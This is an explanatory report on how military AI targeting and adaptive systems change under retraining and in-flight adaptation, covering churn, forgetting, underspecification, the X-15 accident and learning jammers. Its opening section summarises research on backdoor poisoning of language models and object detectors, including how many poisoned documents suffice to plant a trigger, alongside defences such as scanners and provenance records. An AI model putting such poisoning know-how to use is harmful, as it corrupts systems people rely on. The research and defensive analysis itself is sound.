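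Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and put a fixed number of poisoned documents in each training set. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the attack's trigger appeared, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Researchers had previously generally assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large training sets safer.

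Experiments on object detectors have given much less consistent results. In *BadDet+* (2026), poisoned data alone could not plant a reliable backdoor that made objects disappear. Backdoors that changed an object's label worked on only two of the detectors tested, and only when more than half the data was poisoned. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the success of a different attack levelled off once about 0.9% of the training data was poisoned. That figure comes from one older detector and one test video, so it shows only that low percentages can be enough.

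Only one of these experiments used military vehicles. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built a small set of images of military and civilian vehicles, poisoned part of it and trained detectors on it. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial share of the images, so they questioned how practical it would be. They add that militaries guard their data and cameras closely, and that testers would notice if a model stopped recognising an entire class of vehicle.

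The figure of 250 documents therefore does not transfer directly to a curated set of military images. Anyone can put text on the public web, whereas Ukraine controls access to its battlefield footage. The detector experiments also mostly suggest that an attacker must poison a certain share of the images rather than a fixed number, and 0.9% of Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames would be 45,000 frames. But developers who tailor a model to one sector of the front may use only a few hundred images, and 0.9% of a set the size of TNO's is three photographs. A team that starts from a free pretrained model also inherits whatever somebody else put into it, even if the team's own data is clean.

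Distribution shift is currently a better established danger than data poisoning. Researchers have repeatedly measured large drops in performance from it on military or battlefield data, and an enemy can cause it with paint. Researchers have so far poisoned military detectors only under laboratory conditions, and the one test on military vehicles required a great deal of corrupted data.

### Missing ground truth

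Retraining depends on ground truth, the correct answer for each image, established independently of the model. This is often missing after a strike. A one-way drone's video ends at impact, or earlier if jamming cuts the link, and the wreck may be burning, hidden by smoke or behind enemy lines. Vilhurin and colleagues had similar trouble labeling sound recordings. Human listeners estimated each drone's distance because no better measurement was available in combat, and the dataset put several types of small drone into one class because people often could not tell them apart by ear.

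Strike records leave out the errors that developers most need to see, which are the targets the model missed. Suppose that in one week a model marks 60 objects as trucks, crews attack all of them, and later footage confirms that 54 were trucks, so 90% of the model's marks were correct. If 60 trucks used the road that week, the model found 90% of them, but if 500 did, it found only 11%. The strike records would be the same in both cases, because crews don't attack trucks they haven't noticed. The records also make poor training data, because the old model could already recognise all 54 confirmed trucks, and few of them are likely to have stripes.

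Retraining can also reinforce a model's mistakes without any enemy interference. If the model labels a tractor as a truck, the operator may attack it for that reason, and an analyst who later sees the burnt wreck with the model's label beside it may record it as a destroyed truck. The next version then learns from a tractor labelled "truck".

To find what the model missed, analysts can watch a random sample of footage without its boxes, including hours in which it marked nothing. This takes many people, since even a 1% sample of Ukraine's 100,000 monthly video streams would mean watching 1,000 videos each month.

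Drift-detection software can help choose which footage people should check first. It compares incoming images with the training images and raises an alarm when they look different, without needing labels. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three open-source tools on aerial images and found a trade-off between how well and how quickly they detected shifts, which matters on a drone with a small processor. Such a tool might flag zebra stripes on the first day, but it would probably miss the captured tank, because the tank's appearance has not changed.

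### Vetting, testing and rolling back

Developers can check images for tampering before training on them. *AutoDetect* uses a small network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary images. The network reconstructs tampered areas badly, so a large error marks an image for inspection. This scanner outperformed the existing methods it was compared with, though only on a small dataset and against one family of attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) instead looks for what poisoned examples have in common, since a small number of them must all push the model towards the same wrong behaviour to outweigh a much larger clean set.

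Neither method would catch genuine footage of a convincing decoy, so someone has to compare the video with other evidence, such as thermal images or reports from troops nearby. Human labelling provides another check if the labellers work independently of one another and do not see the model's answer first. Where volunteers and private companies do some of the labelling, as in Ukraine, it also matters who labelled what.

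For each image, provenance records list the unit and camera that supplied it, the time, everyone who changed its label, and every model version trained on it. The records do not show whether an image is misleading, but if a labelling contractor turns out to be compromised, developers can use them to find and remove the images that contractor labelled and to identify which drones carry an affected model. Without such records, the developers might have to discard the whole collection.

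Testing on held-out images catches broad damage, such as a new version that misses half of all tanks. It can easily miss a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues warn, because the test images are unlikely to contain the trigger. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Frequent retraining could therefore weaken some attacks as well as let in new ones. Because every check can miss something, INSS (2026), a memorandum from an Israeli research institute, recommends several layers of defence: cleaning the data before training, auditing the finished model and having ways to repair it.

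If a bad version gets through, the developers can roll back to the previous one. This is quick if they have kept the old file and can still reach the weapons, but for cheap attack drones already in crates near the front, a technician may have to open each box. Rolling back also restores the old model's weaknesses. If the developers replaced it because it missed striped trucks, it will miss them again, and crews will have to pick out those trucks by eye while the developers find the corrupted images and retrain without them.

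## What else changes when a model is retrained?

Suppose engineers retrain the quadcopter's recognition model to handle striped trucks, then run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 test images. The old version gets 9,200 right. The new version corrects 500 of the old version's errors but gets 300 images wrong that the old version got right, so accuracy rises from 92% to 94%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
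|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

Half of the new version's 600 errors are on images that the old version handled correctly, so operators can no longer rely on the weapon in some cases where they previously could. If many of those 300 images show minibuses that the new version labels as military trucks, the update may have made the weapon more dangerous even though the new version is more accurate on average. The accuracy figures do not show this, because a rise from 92% to 94% is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 600 new errors.

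### Churn and negative flips

Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different answers. In the example it is at least 8%, from the 500 fixes and the 300 new errors. It is higher if the versions also give different labels to some of the 300 images that both get wrong. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same change in accuracy can come with very different amounts of churn. When a classifier with two possible answers improves from 90% to 91%, churn may be as low as 1%, if every change is a fix, or as high as 19%, if the new version fixes all the old errors (10% of cases) but gets another 9% wrong.

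Measuring churn requires no labels. Developers can run both versions on any drone footage and ask analysts to review only the frames where the outputs differ. This method saves a great deal of labelling, but it does not reveal trucks that both versions miss.

Churn counts good and bad changes alike. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, separated out the bad ones, which they called negative flips. A negative flip is a regression: the old version was right and the new one is wrong. The negative flip rate is

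NFR = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test cases)

which is 300/10,000, or 3%, in the example. If the two versions made their errors independently, about 92% × 6% = 5.5% of the images would flip, so a rate of 3% means that the versions share many of their weaknesses. Some researchers divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 3.3% here, so published rates are not always comparable.

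The rate also doesn't reflect how serious each flip is. Labelling a tank as a truck counts the same as labelling a minibus as a truck, so a commander would want to see the flips sorted by type.

### Randomness in training

Retraining can cause negative flips even if nobody changes the data. Training usually begins from random weights and takes the images in random order, so small differences between runs build up over thousands of steps. Many combinations of weights give nearly the same average loss, and each run ends at a different one. The resulting models agree on easy images but often disagree on hard ones.

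Yan and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-152, twice on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, changing only the starting weights. Both models were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, the error rate barely changed between the two runs, from 30.24% to 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the images went from right to wrong. When ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, about 3% of the images still went from right to wrong.

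Yan and colleagues found negative flips even when retraining started from the old weights, as it usually does. Developers can't simply remove the randomness, because many causes of churn also help a network perform well, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, makes a run repeatable only on identical data, and developers retrain in order to use new data.

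Many flips are borderline cases. In simulations of medical predictions, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that instability was concentrated near the decision threshold. However, *ELODI* (2022) reports that negative flips in image recognition also include mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence. Raising the drone's confidence threshold would therefore hide only some of the new errors.

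### Forgetting old classes and crowding them

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model loses earlier abilities while training on new material. Suppose the quadcopter's model recognises 15 types of vehicle, and engineers continue training it on images of a sixteenth type only. The training loss now measures errors on the new type alone. Most of the weights used to recognise the new type also help to recognise the other 15, and each training step changes them. If the model stops recognising one of the older types, the training loss does not rise, so further training does not correct the error.

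Forgetting is still a problem in military target recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, describes learning new classes without forgetting old ones as a core challenge. Forgetting can also occur when the classes stay the same. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) examined detectors trained on successive sets of thermal drone images and identified changes in target size as a main cause. An interceptor's model might therefore become worse at spotting nearby drones after training on distant ones.

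The simplest protection is replay, or mixing old images into the new training set. TNO's researchers did this with their infrared detector, and it lost no accuracy on the original datasets. Russia's V2U reportedly uses a detector from the YOLO family. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) found that replay significantly reduced forgetting in YOLO when the new model was also trained to imitate the old one's outputs.

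Replay requires access to the old data. That is easy for a ministry with a central store, but harder for a field unit that retrains a supplier's model on its own footage. *P-SER* (2026) describes a possible alternative for radar recognition of ships and reflectors. In tests on simulated and measured data, its method improved accuracy and stability without keeping examples of the old classes.

Adding new classes can make a model worse at recognizing old ones, even when engineers keep every old image in the training set. Suppose a photograph of a truck scores 0.6 for "truck" and 0.3 for the nearest rival, "bus". The difference, 0.3, is one measure of the margin. If engineers add the class "fuel tanker", part of the "truck" score goes to the new class because fuel tankers look much like trucks, and the margin shrinks. A small change in the weights may then put the wrong label first.

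In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet categories, then trained a new version from scratch on all 1,000. On test images from the original 500, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.15% of the images were classified correctly by the old version but incorrectly by the new one. Adding a vehicle to a weapon's target library may likewise change how well the weapon recognises other vehicles whose entries have not changed.

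### Underspecification

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test images but behave differently elsewhere. One model might recognise trucks mainly by their wheels, and another mainly by the shape of the cab. Both pass the test, but only the second still works when deep snow covers the wheels. Developers can't use the test results to choose between them, so which one the drone carries depends on chance.

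D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary images barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. The standard deviation was smaller for changes in brightness, at 0.3 points.

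More training data did not remove the problem. In a set of 30 larger networks that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The test included only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, but it used a model that developers intended for clinics.

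Underspecification differs from distribution shift, which alone should affect identically trained models in much the same way. Underspecification is a particular problem for a weapon that developers retrain often. Suppose testers spend a winter showing that version 7 of the quadcopter's model works in snow. Version 8 may match it on the standard test set and still do much worse in snow, even if the engineers kept all the old training images. The testers won't know how much of the winter's evidence applies to version 8 until they test that version in snow too.

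An update can also make a model vulnerable to deliberately manipulated inputs that the old version withstood, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes. Enemy camouflage that failed before an update may therefore work after it.

Developers can look for such differences before release. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement among nearly equally good models to estimate how much churn an update would cause. For the quadcopter, a team could train ten candidates on the same data and compare them on footage of snow, smoke and unfamiliar terrain. If the candidates disagree widely on one kind of footage, the next version is most likely to behave differently there.

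### Operators who know an earlier version

Operators learn where a model makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this effect with paid online workers in a simple game. The players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could also have the game work out the answer, which earned nothing. They could not judge the objects themselves, but they could learn that Marvin's advice was wrong for, say, blue squares.

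Each player saw 150 objects. Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors, leaving Marvin wrong only about small blue squares. These players did better than before. For others the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right, and they scored lower than players whose Marvin had not changed. Scores levelled off again as the players learned the new pattern of errors.

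The game's payoffs show how a better adviser can lead to worse decisions. A player who knows exactly where the 80% version fails accepts its advice only on the other objects and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update moves all of Marvin's errors to objects on which the player trusts its advice. The player still rejects the advice on blue squares, although it is now correct, and accepts it on the other 80% of objects. The accepted advice is right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%, so average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. This is the extreme case, since some errors usually stay where they were.

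A drone crew could have the same problem. Suppose the crew has used the old version for three months and learned that it often mistakes greenhouses for trucks but is reliable on roads. The new version no longer makes that mistake, but it sometimes labels a minibus as a military truck. A crew that doesn't know about these changes will ignore real trucks parked beside greenhouses and may attack a minibus.

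Unlike Bansal's players, the crew can look at the video and judge for itself, which should prevent many such mistakes when the image is clear. But the players learned the result of every decision, whereas a crew may never find out what it hit, so its understanding of the model's errors could stay out of date for much longer. If a unit stores old and new drones together, its operators also need to know which version of the model each one carries. Even when drones choose their own targets, a commander who decides which area to send them to relies on some idea of what they get wrong.

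Training the operators again would help, but Bansal and colleagues point out that this is impractical if updates are frequent, and that developers often cannot summarise the changes in terms people understand. It would be easier to show each crew a few dozen images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The developers already have these from comparing the versions.

### Remedies and what they cost

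Most methods for preventing regressions keep the new model close to the old one. Cormier and colleagues did this by changing the training labels. Where the old model was right, they replaced the label with a blend of the correct answer and the old model's output. In nine tests across three datasets and three kinds of model, this reduced churn by 14% to 46%. The new version's accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. The models were small and used tabular data, so the results may not carry over to image recognition.

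Distillation trains the new model to match the old model's outputs as well as the correct labels. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, showed that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. Its drawback is that the new model also learns to copy the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which gives more weight to the images that the old model got right:

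total loss = L + λ · Σ (α + β · c) · D

Here L is the ordinary loss, D is the difference between the two models' outputs for an image, and c is 1 if the old model was right about that image and 0 if not. λ sets the overall weight given to matching the old model's outputs. With α = 1 and β = 5, the setting that worked best, matching counts six times as much for an image the old model got right as for one it got wrong.

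Ricci and colleagues designed margin-preserving training for updates that add classes. It adds a bonus to the new classes' scores during training, so the model must learn wider margins for the old classes, and removes the bonus when the model is in use. The new model also learns from both the old version and a separately trained new one, so that it does not perform poorly on the added classes.

| Update and method | Negative flip rate | Error rate of new version |
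|---|---|---|
| **Same data and classes** (Yan and colleagues) | | |
| No remedy | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Average of 16 models | 1.70% | 25.98% |
| **Classes doubled from 500 to 1,000** (Ricci and colleagues) | | |
| No remedy | 9.15% | 32.88% |
| Focal distillation | 7.55% | 34.70% |
| Margin-preserving training | 6.09% | 32.76% |

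When the classes stayed the same, focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the regressions and raised the error rate by only 0.18 percentage points. When the number of classes doubled, it was much less effective and reduced accuracy more. Margin-preserving training removed more regressions in that case without raising the overall error rate, but two-thirds remained. It also requires developers to train an extra model and find a suitable size for the bonus.

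Averaging 16 models produced the fewest regressions and the lowest error rate, but it took 187 million weights instead of 12 million, which is a poor fit for a cheap drone's processor. Both the old and the new version also had to be averages. However, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that averaging separately initialised models did not consistently reduce churn between training runs on different samples of data. Bagging, in which each model trains on its own random resample of the data, reduced it in every trial. Weapons developers retrain to use new data, so the 2026 comparison is more relevant to them.

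A drone could instead carry both versions and choose between their answers, though it would have to run two models. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reported fewer negative flips from this approach than from distillation or averaging. But Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found it hard to tell when the old version should take over. They looked across six language-model updates for signs that a particular answer had regressed. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence ranked a regression as riskier than another case more than 80% of the time, provided the researchers already knew that the old model had been right. Without that knowledge, which a drone in flight would also lack, the figure fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

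Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This also lost some of the new model's correct answers, so only one of the three trials they describe in detail produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Language models differ greatly from target detectors, but a drone that switches between model versions would face the same trade-off.

All these remedies make sense only if the old version's correct answers are still worth preserving, which is reasonable to expect for a truck whose appearance has not changed. But once decoys outnumber the enemy's real missile launchers, high scores for "launcher" would usually be wrong. Distillation on last year's images would pull the new model back towards those scores, so the developers would have to remove or relabel those images first.

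## Can a weapon adapt safely during a mission?

Engineers who retrain a model on the ground can test the new version before a weapon flies with it. When a model changes in flight, no one can test the new version before it is used, so the weapon's designers have to show beforehand that any changes it might make are acceptable. For flight controls, they can sometimes prove this mathematically because a gyroscope continuously measures how far the aircraft's motion is from what was commanded. Jammers and recognition models get a much less reliable signal of their errors, so their guarantees are weaker.

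### A controller that provably settles

Take the quadcopter with a chipped propeller, and let x be the difference between the turn rate that its controller commands and the turn rate that its gyroscope measures. In the simplest model, the error changes at the rate

x′ = ax + u

where u is the correction from the motors and a describes how fast the error grows if nothing corrects it. With a = 2 per second, an uncorrected error doubles about every third of a second. The value of a depends on the damage, so the controller does not know it. A fixed controller applies u = −kx, with a gain k that engineers chose before the flight, and it works only if k is larger than a. An adaptive controller applies the same correction but keeps raising the gain while any error remains:

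u = −kx, k′ = g x²

The constant g sets how fast it adapts.

The proof that this works uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves rather like energy. It is never negative, and if it can never rise, the system cannot run away. Pick any positive number c and let k* = a + c, which is a gain large enough to do the job. The controller never needs to know k*, which appears only in the proof. Now define

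V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

and work out how V changes over time:

V′ = x·x′ + (k − k*)·k′/g
= (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x²
= (a − k*)x²
= −c x²

The changing gain k cancels out. Since V never rises, x and k both stay bounded. The total of c x² over the whole flight cannot exceed the starting value of V, and x cannot jump, so the error x must approach zero. The gain k can only increase and is bounded, so it levels off.

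The proof allows the error to grow a lot before it shrinks. If the gain k starts at zero and the error starts at x₀, the error peaks at √(x₀² + a²/g) when k reaches a, and the gain settles at a + √(a² + g x₀²). With a = 2, x₀ = 1 and g = 10, the error peaks at 1.18 and the gain settles at about 5.7. With g = 0.1, the error peaks at 6.4. The proof holds for both drones, but the one with g = 0.1 may crash before its error shrinks.

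### Where the proof stops applying

Full stability proofs for the main discrete-time adaptive controllers arrived only at the end of the 1970s, and *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that they held "under some ideal conditions". In the scalar example, these are a perfect gyroscope, motors that respond instantly and unlimited thrust, none of which a real aircraft has.

Gyroscope measurements are noisy. The controller squares them, and a square is never negative, so noise can only raise the gain. If the measured signal has a mean square of 0.01 and g = 10, the gain rises by 0.1 per second, or 6 per minute, for as long as the drone flies.

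A high gain can destabilize a real drone, although it does no harm in the equations above. In a real drone the correction arrives slightly late, and if it is also strong, it pushes the error past zero. With a = 2 and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the drone begins to swing uncontrollably once the gain k passes about 30. Noise would raise the gain from 5.7 to that level in roughly four minutes, and the flight would look normal during that time.

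Charles Rohrs and colleagues made this problem famous in 1985. They showed that standard adaptive controllers, with sound proofs behind them, could become unstable when the aircraft or machine had small, fast dynamics that the designers had left out of their model. Engineers have since added several standard fixes:

- A dead zone stops adaptation while the measured error is smaller than some threshold, so that ordinary noise does not move the gain.
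- Leakage makes the gain decay slowly, using k′ = g x² − σk. With σ = 0.01, the noise in the example would hold the gain at 10. If the air then becomes very calm, however, the gain can leak away until it is below a and the error starts growing again.
- Projection keeps the gain between fixed limits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that this keeps the whole system bounded for a certain class of neglected dynamics, and demonstrates the result on Rohrs's example.

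To set a ceiling on the gain, engineers need a rough idea of how bad the damage could be. But if they know that a will never exceed 3, a fixed gain of 5 would also steady this simple drone without adaptation. The usual reason to adapt is therefore better performance, since a fixed controller that can cope with the worst damage may respond badly the rest of the time.

The motors' thrust is also limited. If they can supply a correction of at most U, no controller can recover from an error larger than U/a. For a = 2 and U = 10 that limit is 5, so the slowly adapting drone above would be lost. Designers can make the adaptation rule account for these limits. In F-16 simulations, *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) found that a controller designed this way stayed stable when its commands hit the limits and outperformed a non-adaptive one.

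### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which predated the stability proofs. The MH-96 kept its gain as high as the aircraft could tolerate by raising it until the control surfaces began a slight, rapid oscillation, then lowering it a little. The gain had to change during flight because the surfaces had a great deal of air to push against at 50,000 feet and almost none at 350,000.

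The system flew 65 times. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it handled re-entry better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft, although pilots rated the two types about equally in most other phases of flight. A serious weakness was that large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation that the gain changer monitored, which made the gain rise when it should have fallen. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available movement of the tail.

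On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. An experiment's motor began arcing at about 90,000 feet and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The plane drifted off its heading, and Adams probably did not recognise this, partly because one instrument could display two different things. The plane went into a spin at around Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin after three turns, but the plane was then in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller went into a self-sustaining oscillation, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

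The controller did not start this chain of events. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) examine electrical, instrument and flight-control failures together. But they conclude that loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented this by disengaging the controller when he switched to manual control. They think he forgot, under an extremely high workload. A missile has no pilot to disengage its controller, so it cannot rely on this safeguard.

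Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight by assuming that one control surface suddenly lost 80% of its effect. The simulated aircraft went out of control with the old controller, but recovered and completed the manoeuvre with a modern one that had a stability proof. They also claim that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with a modern controller, but the simulation is not enough to support this. The 80% loss represented an electrical fault whose real effects were more complicated, and the real X-15 recovered from its spin, while the simulated one with the old controller did not.

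*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) notes that the accident was the only one in aerospace, as of 2014, to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is mildly reassuring, though such vehicles have been rare.

### NASA's F-15 tests

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 in which small neural networks adjusted the flight controls in real time. Engineers used the flight computer to simulate damage, for example by freezing the left half of the movable tail, so that pulling the nose up also rolled the aircraft. The networks were meant to detect and correct the resulting errors without information about what had failed.

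Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold position, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these scores for fine tracking:

| Where the tail froze | Pilot A, adaptation off | Pilot A, adaptation on | Pilot B, adaptation off | Pilot B, adaptation on (pitch / roll) |
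|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but it made the aircraft prone to rolling from side to side when Pilot B flew it, with each correction contributing to the next swing. Pilot A never had this problem in formation flight. Without adaptation, the aircraft should have handled almost identically in all three cases. But the networks learned from each pilot's stick movements, so their weights ended up different and the aircraft handled differently.

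Engineers later traced the problem to a weight that fed roll measurements into the pitch controls and had grown large. A second weight could have offset it, and when they raised that weight in a computer model, the roll response returned to normal. In flight, the second weight had barely moved because of a dead zone, a standard protection against learning too much that stops weights from adapting when errors are small. The designers had set the threshold at 120% of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors stayed below that even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would have let the correction through but might have made the networks react to noise.

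These results are less discouraging than they look, because the simulated failures were mild and both pilots learned to fly with them, which left the networks little to improve. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues also report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that adaptation did no harm when nothing had failed. But the system had needed a great deal of tuning in the simulator, which they acknowledge contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures.

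### Missiles and guided bombs

Adapting safely in flight is harder for a missile than for an F-15. *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (Fisher and Ridgely, 2020), by two Raytheon engineers, explains why. A missile may go from below the speed of sound to above it within seconds, and the effect of its fins can change by more than 100% during a single manoeuvre. A missile that steers with tail fins also moves the wrong way at first. To make it climb, the fins push the tail down, so the whole missile drops slightly before its nose comes up and it gains lift. A simple adaptive controller may respond to the drop by pushing harder in the wrong direction.

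They also show the gain growing, as in the scalar example, but for a different reason. When the missile turns, the airflow makes it roll. The adaptive controller tries to cancel the roll, but the fins respond with a lag, so some error always remains and the gain keeps climbing.

Raytheon argues that adaptation lets a missile respond faster. At high flight speeds, a fixed controller that tolerates large aerodynamic uncertainty makes the missile respond much more slowly. Adding adaptation to a faster-responding controller kept most of its response speed and let it tolerate more uncertainty. In simulations with randomly varied conditions, the fixed controller lost stability in some runs, while the adaptive one stayed stable in all of them. Raytheon also flew missiles with controllers deliberately designed for the wrong airframe. In some tests, the missile flew pre-programmed manoeuvres before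 the adaptive controller switched on, and the controller then learned the right values accurately.

Those manoeuvres produced plenty of data for the controller to learn from. In a real attack, a missile flies nearly straight until its final turn towards the target, so the controller gets little data on how the missile handles until that turn, when the data matter most. Fisher and Ridgely say that guided flights therefore need high learning rates, which also make a controller more sensitive to noise.

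Engineers have also flight-tested adaptive autopilots on guided bombs, which are slower and simpler. Part of the appeal is lower cost, because developers can fit one guidance kit to bombs of different shapes and weights and let the autopilot make up for differences that would otherwise require separate wind-tunnel tests and tuning. None of these autopilots learns what to attack. An adaptive autopilot might help a bomb follow its path more accurately, but the bomb would still head for the coordinates that somebody entered.

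### Jammers that learn

A jammer on an aircraft usually identifies an enemy radar, then looks up a countermeasure that engineers prepared for it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says this approach is becoming less effective because modern radars are programmable and can behave in ways nobody has recorded. Its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) aimed to generate countermeasures to unfamiliar radars during the flight. A related programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), aimed to do the same for radio communications.

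In Microwave Journal's *Revolutionary EW Technology to Detect and Counter Emerging Radar Threats*, an executive of ARC's contractor BAE Systems describes the system's three-step loop. The jammer works out what the new radar is doing, builds a signal to counter it, and judges whether the signal worked. The third step is the weak one because the jammer cannot see the enemy's screen and has to infer success from the radar's own transmissions. If the radar stops tracking the aircraft, the jamming may have worked, or the aircraft may have flown behind a hill. The radar's operator could also pretend to lose track of the aircraft, so that the jammer learns to prefer a signal that does nothing.

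Mathematical guarantees for learning by trial and error concern average results over many attempts, and the simplest ones assume that each option's chance of success stays constant. Suppose one jamming signal works 60% of the time and another 40%. A learner needs roughly 50 tries of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. An aircraft that a missile battery is tracking may get only a few tries, and the radar may change its behaviour after the third. Such a radar is non-stationary, meaning that what worked earlier in the flight may not predict what will work next.

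BAE tested its system in a closed loop, where the simulated threat reacted to the system's signals, and said that it countered advanced threats there. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Ups Funding for Autonomous Electronic Warfare Work* (2016) reports that the next step was to test it against the most advanced American radars. The new contract also covered help with moving ARC's techniques onto aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters, according to GovConWire's *BAE Secures DARPA Cognitive Electronic Warfare Tech Project Contract Modification* (2016). That plan alone doesn't establish which jammers now in service learn in flight. Militaries have good reason to keep this secret, since an enemy who knew how a jammer learned could try to mislead it.

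A learning jammer can do harm without firing anything, for example by disrupting friendly radios or a civilian airport's radar. Engineers can prevent much of this by putting a list of forbidden frequencies and a power limit in code that the learning software cannot alter.

### Recognition models that adjust in flight

Test-time adaptation means changing a recognition model while it is in use, with no labels. Suppose the quadcopter flies into fog and its scores become uncertain, perhaps 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "bus". One common method adjusts some of the weights to make the scores more decisive. It does this by lowering their entropy,

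H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the score for each class. For scores of 0.6 and 0.4 the entropy is 0.67, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. This often helps, because a model's more confident guesses tend to be right and the adjustment strengthens whatever it already leans towards.

A score of 0.9 for "bus" has the same entropy as 0.9 for "truck". If the object is a truck and the model leans towards "bus", the update makes it more confident in that mistake, and the updated model then processes the next frame. A model can reach zero entropy, the lowest possible value, by calling every object a truck with complete certainty, which researchers call collapse. A gyroscope measures the growing error when an adaptive flight controller makes things worse, but a recognition model's entropy falls as it collapses, so by its own measure of success it appears to be improving.

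In 2023 Press and colleagues measured collapse by testing methods for continual adaptation on ordinary photographs whose distortions slowly changed. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a model that had not adapted. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals did as well as the best methods or better. The tests were much longer than a quadcopter's flight, so a drone might land before its model collapsed. But a drone over a single road sees many similar frames in a row, which are a poor basis for adjusting a model that has to recognise other things later.

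### Bounds, monitors and fallback

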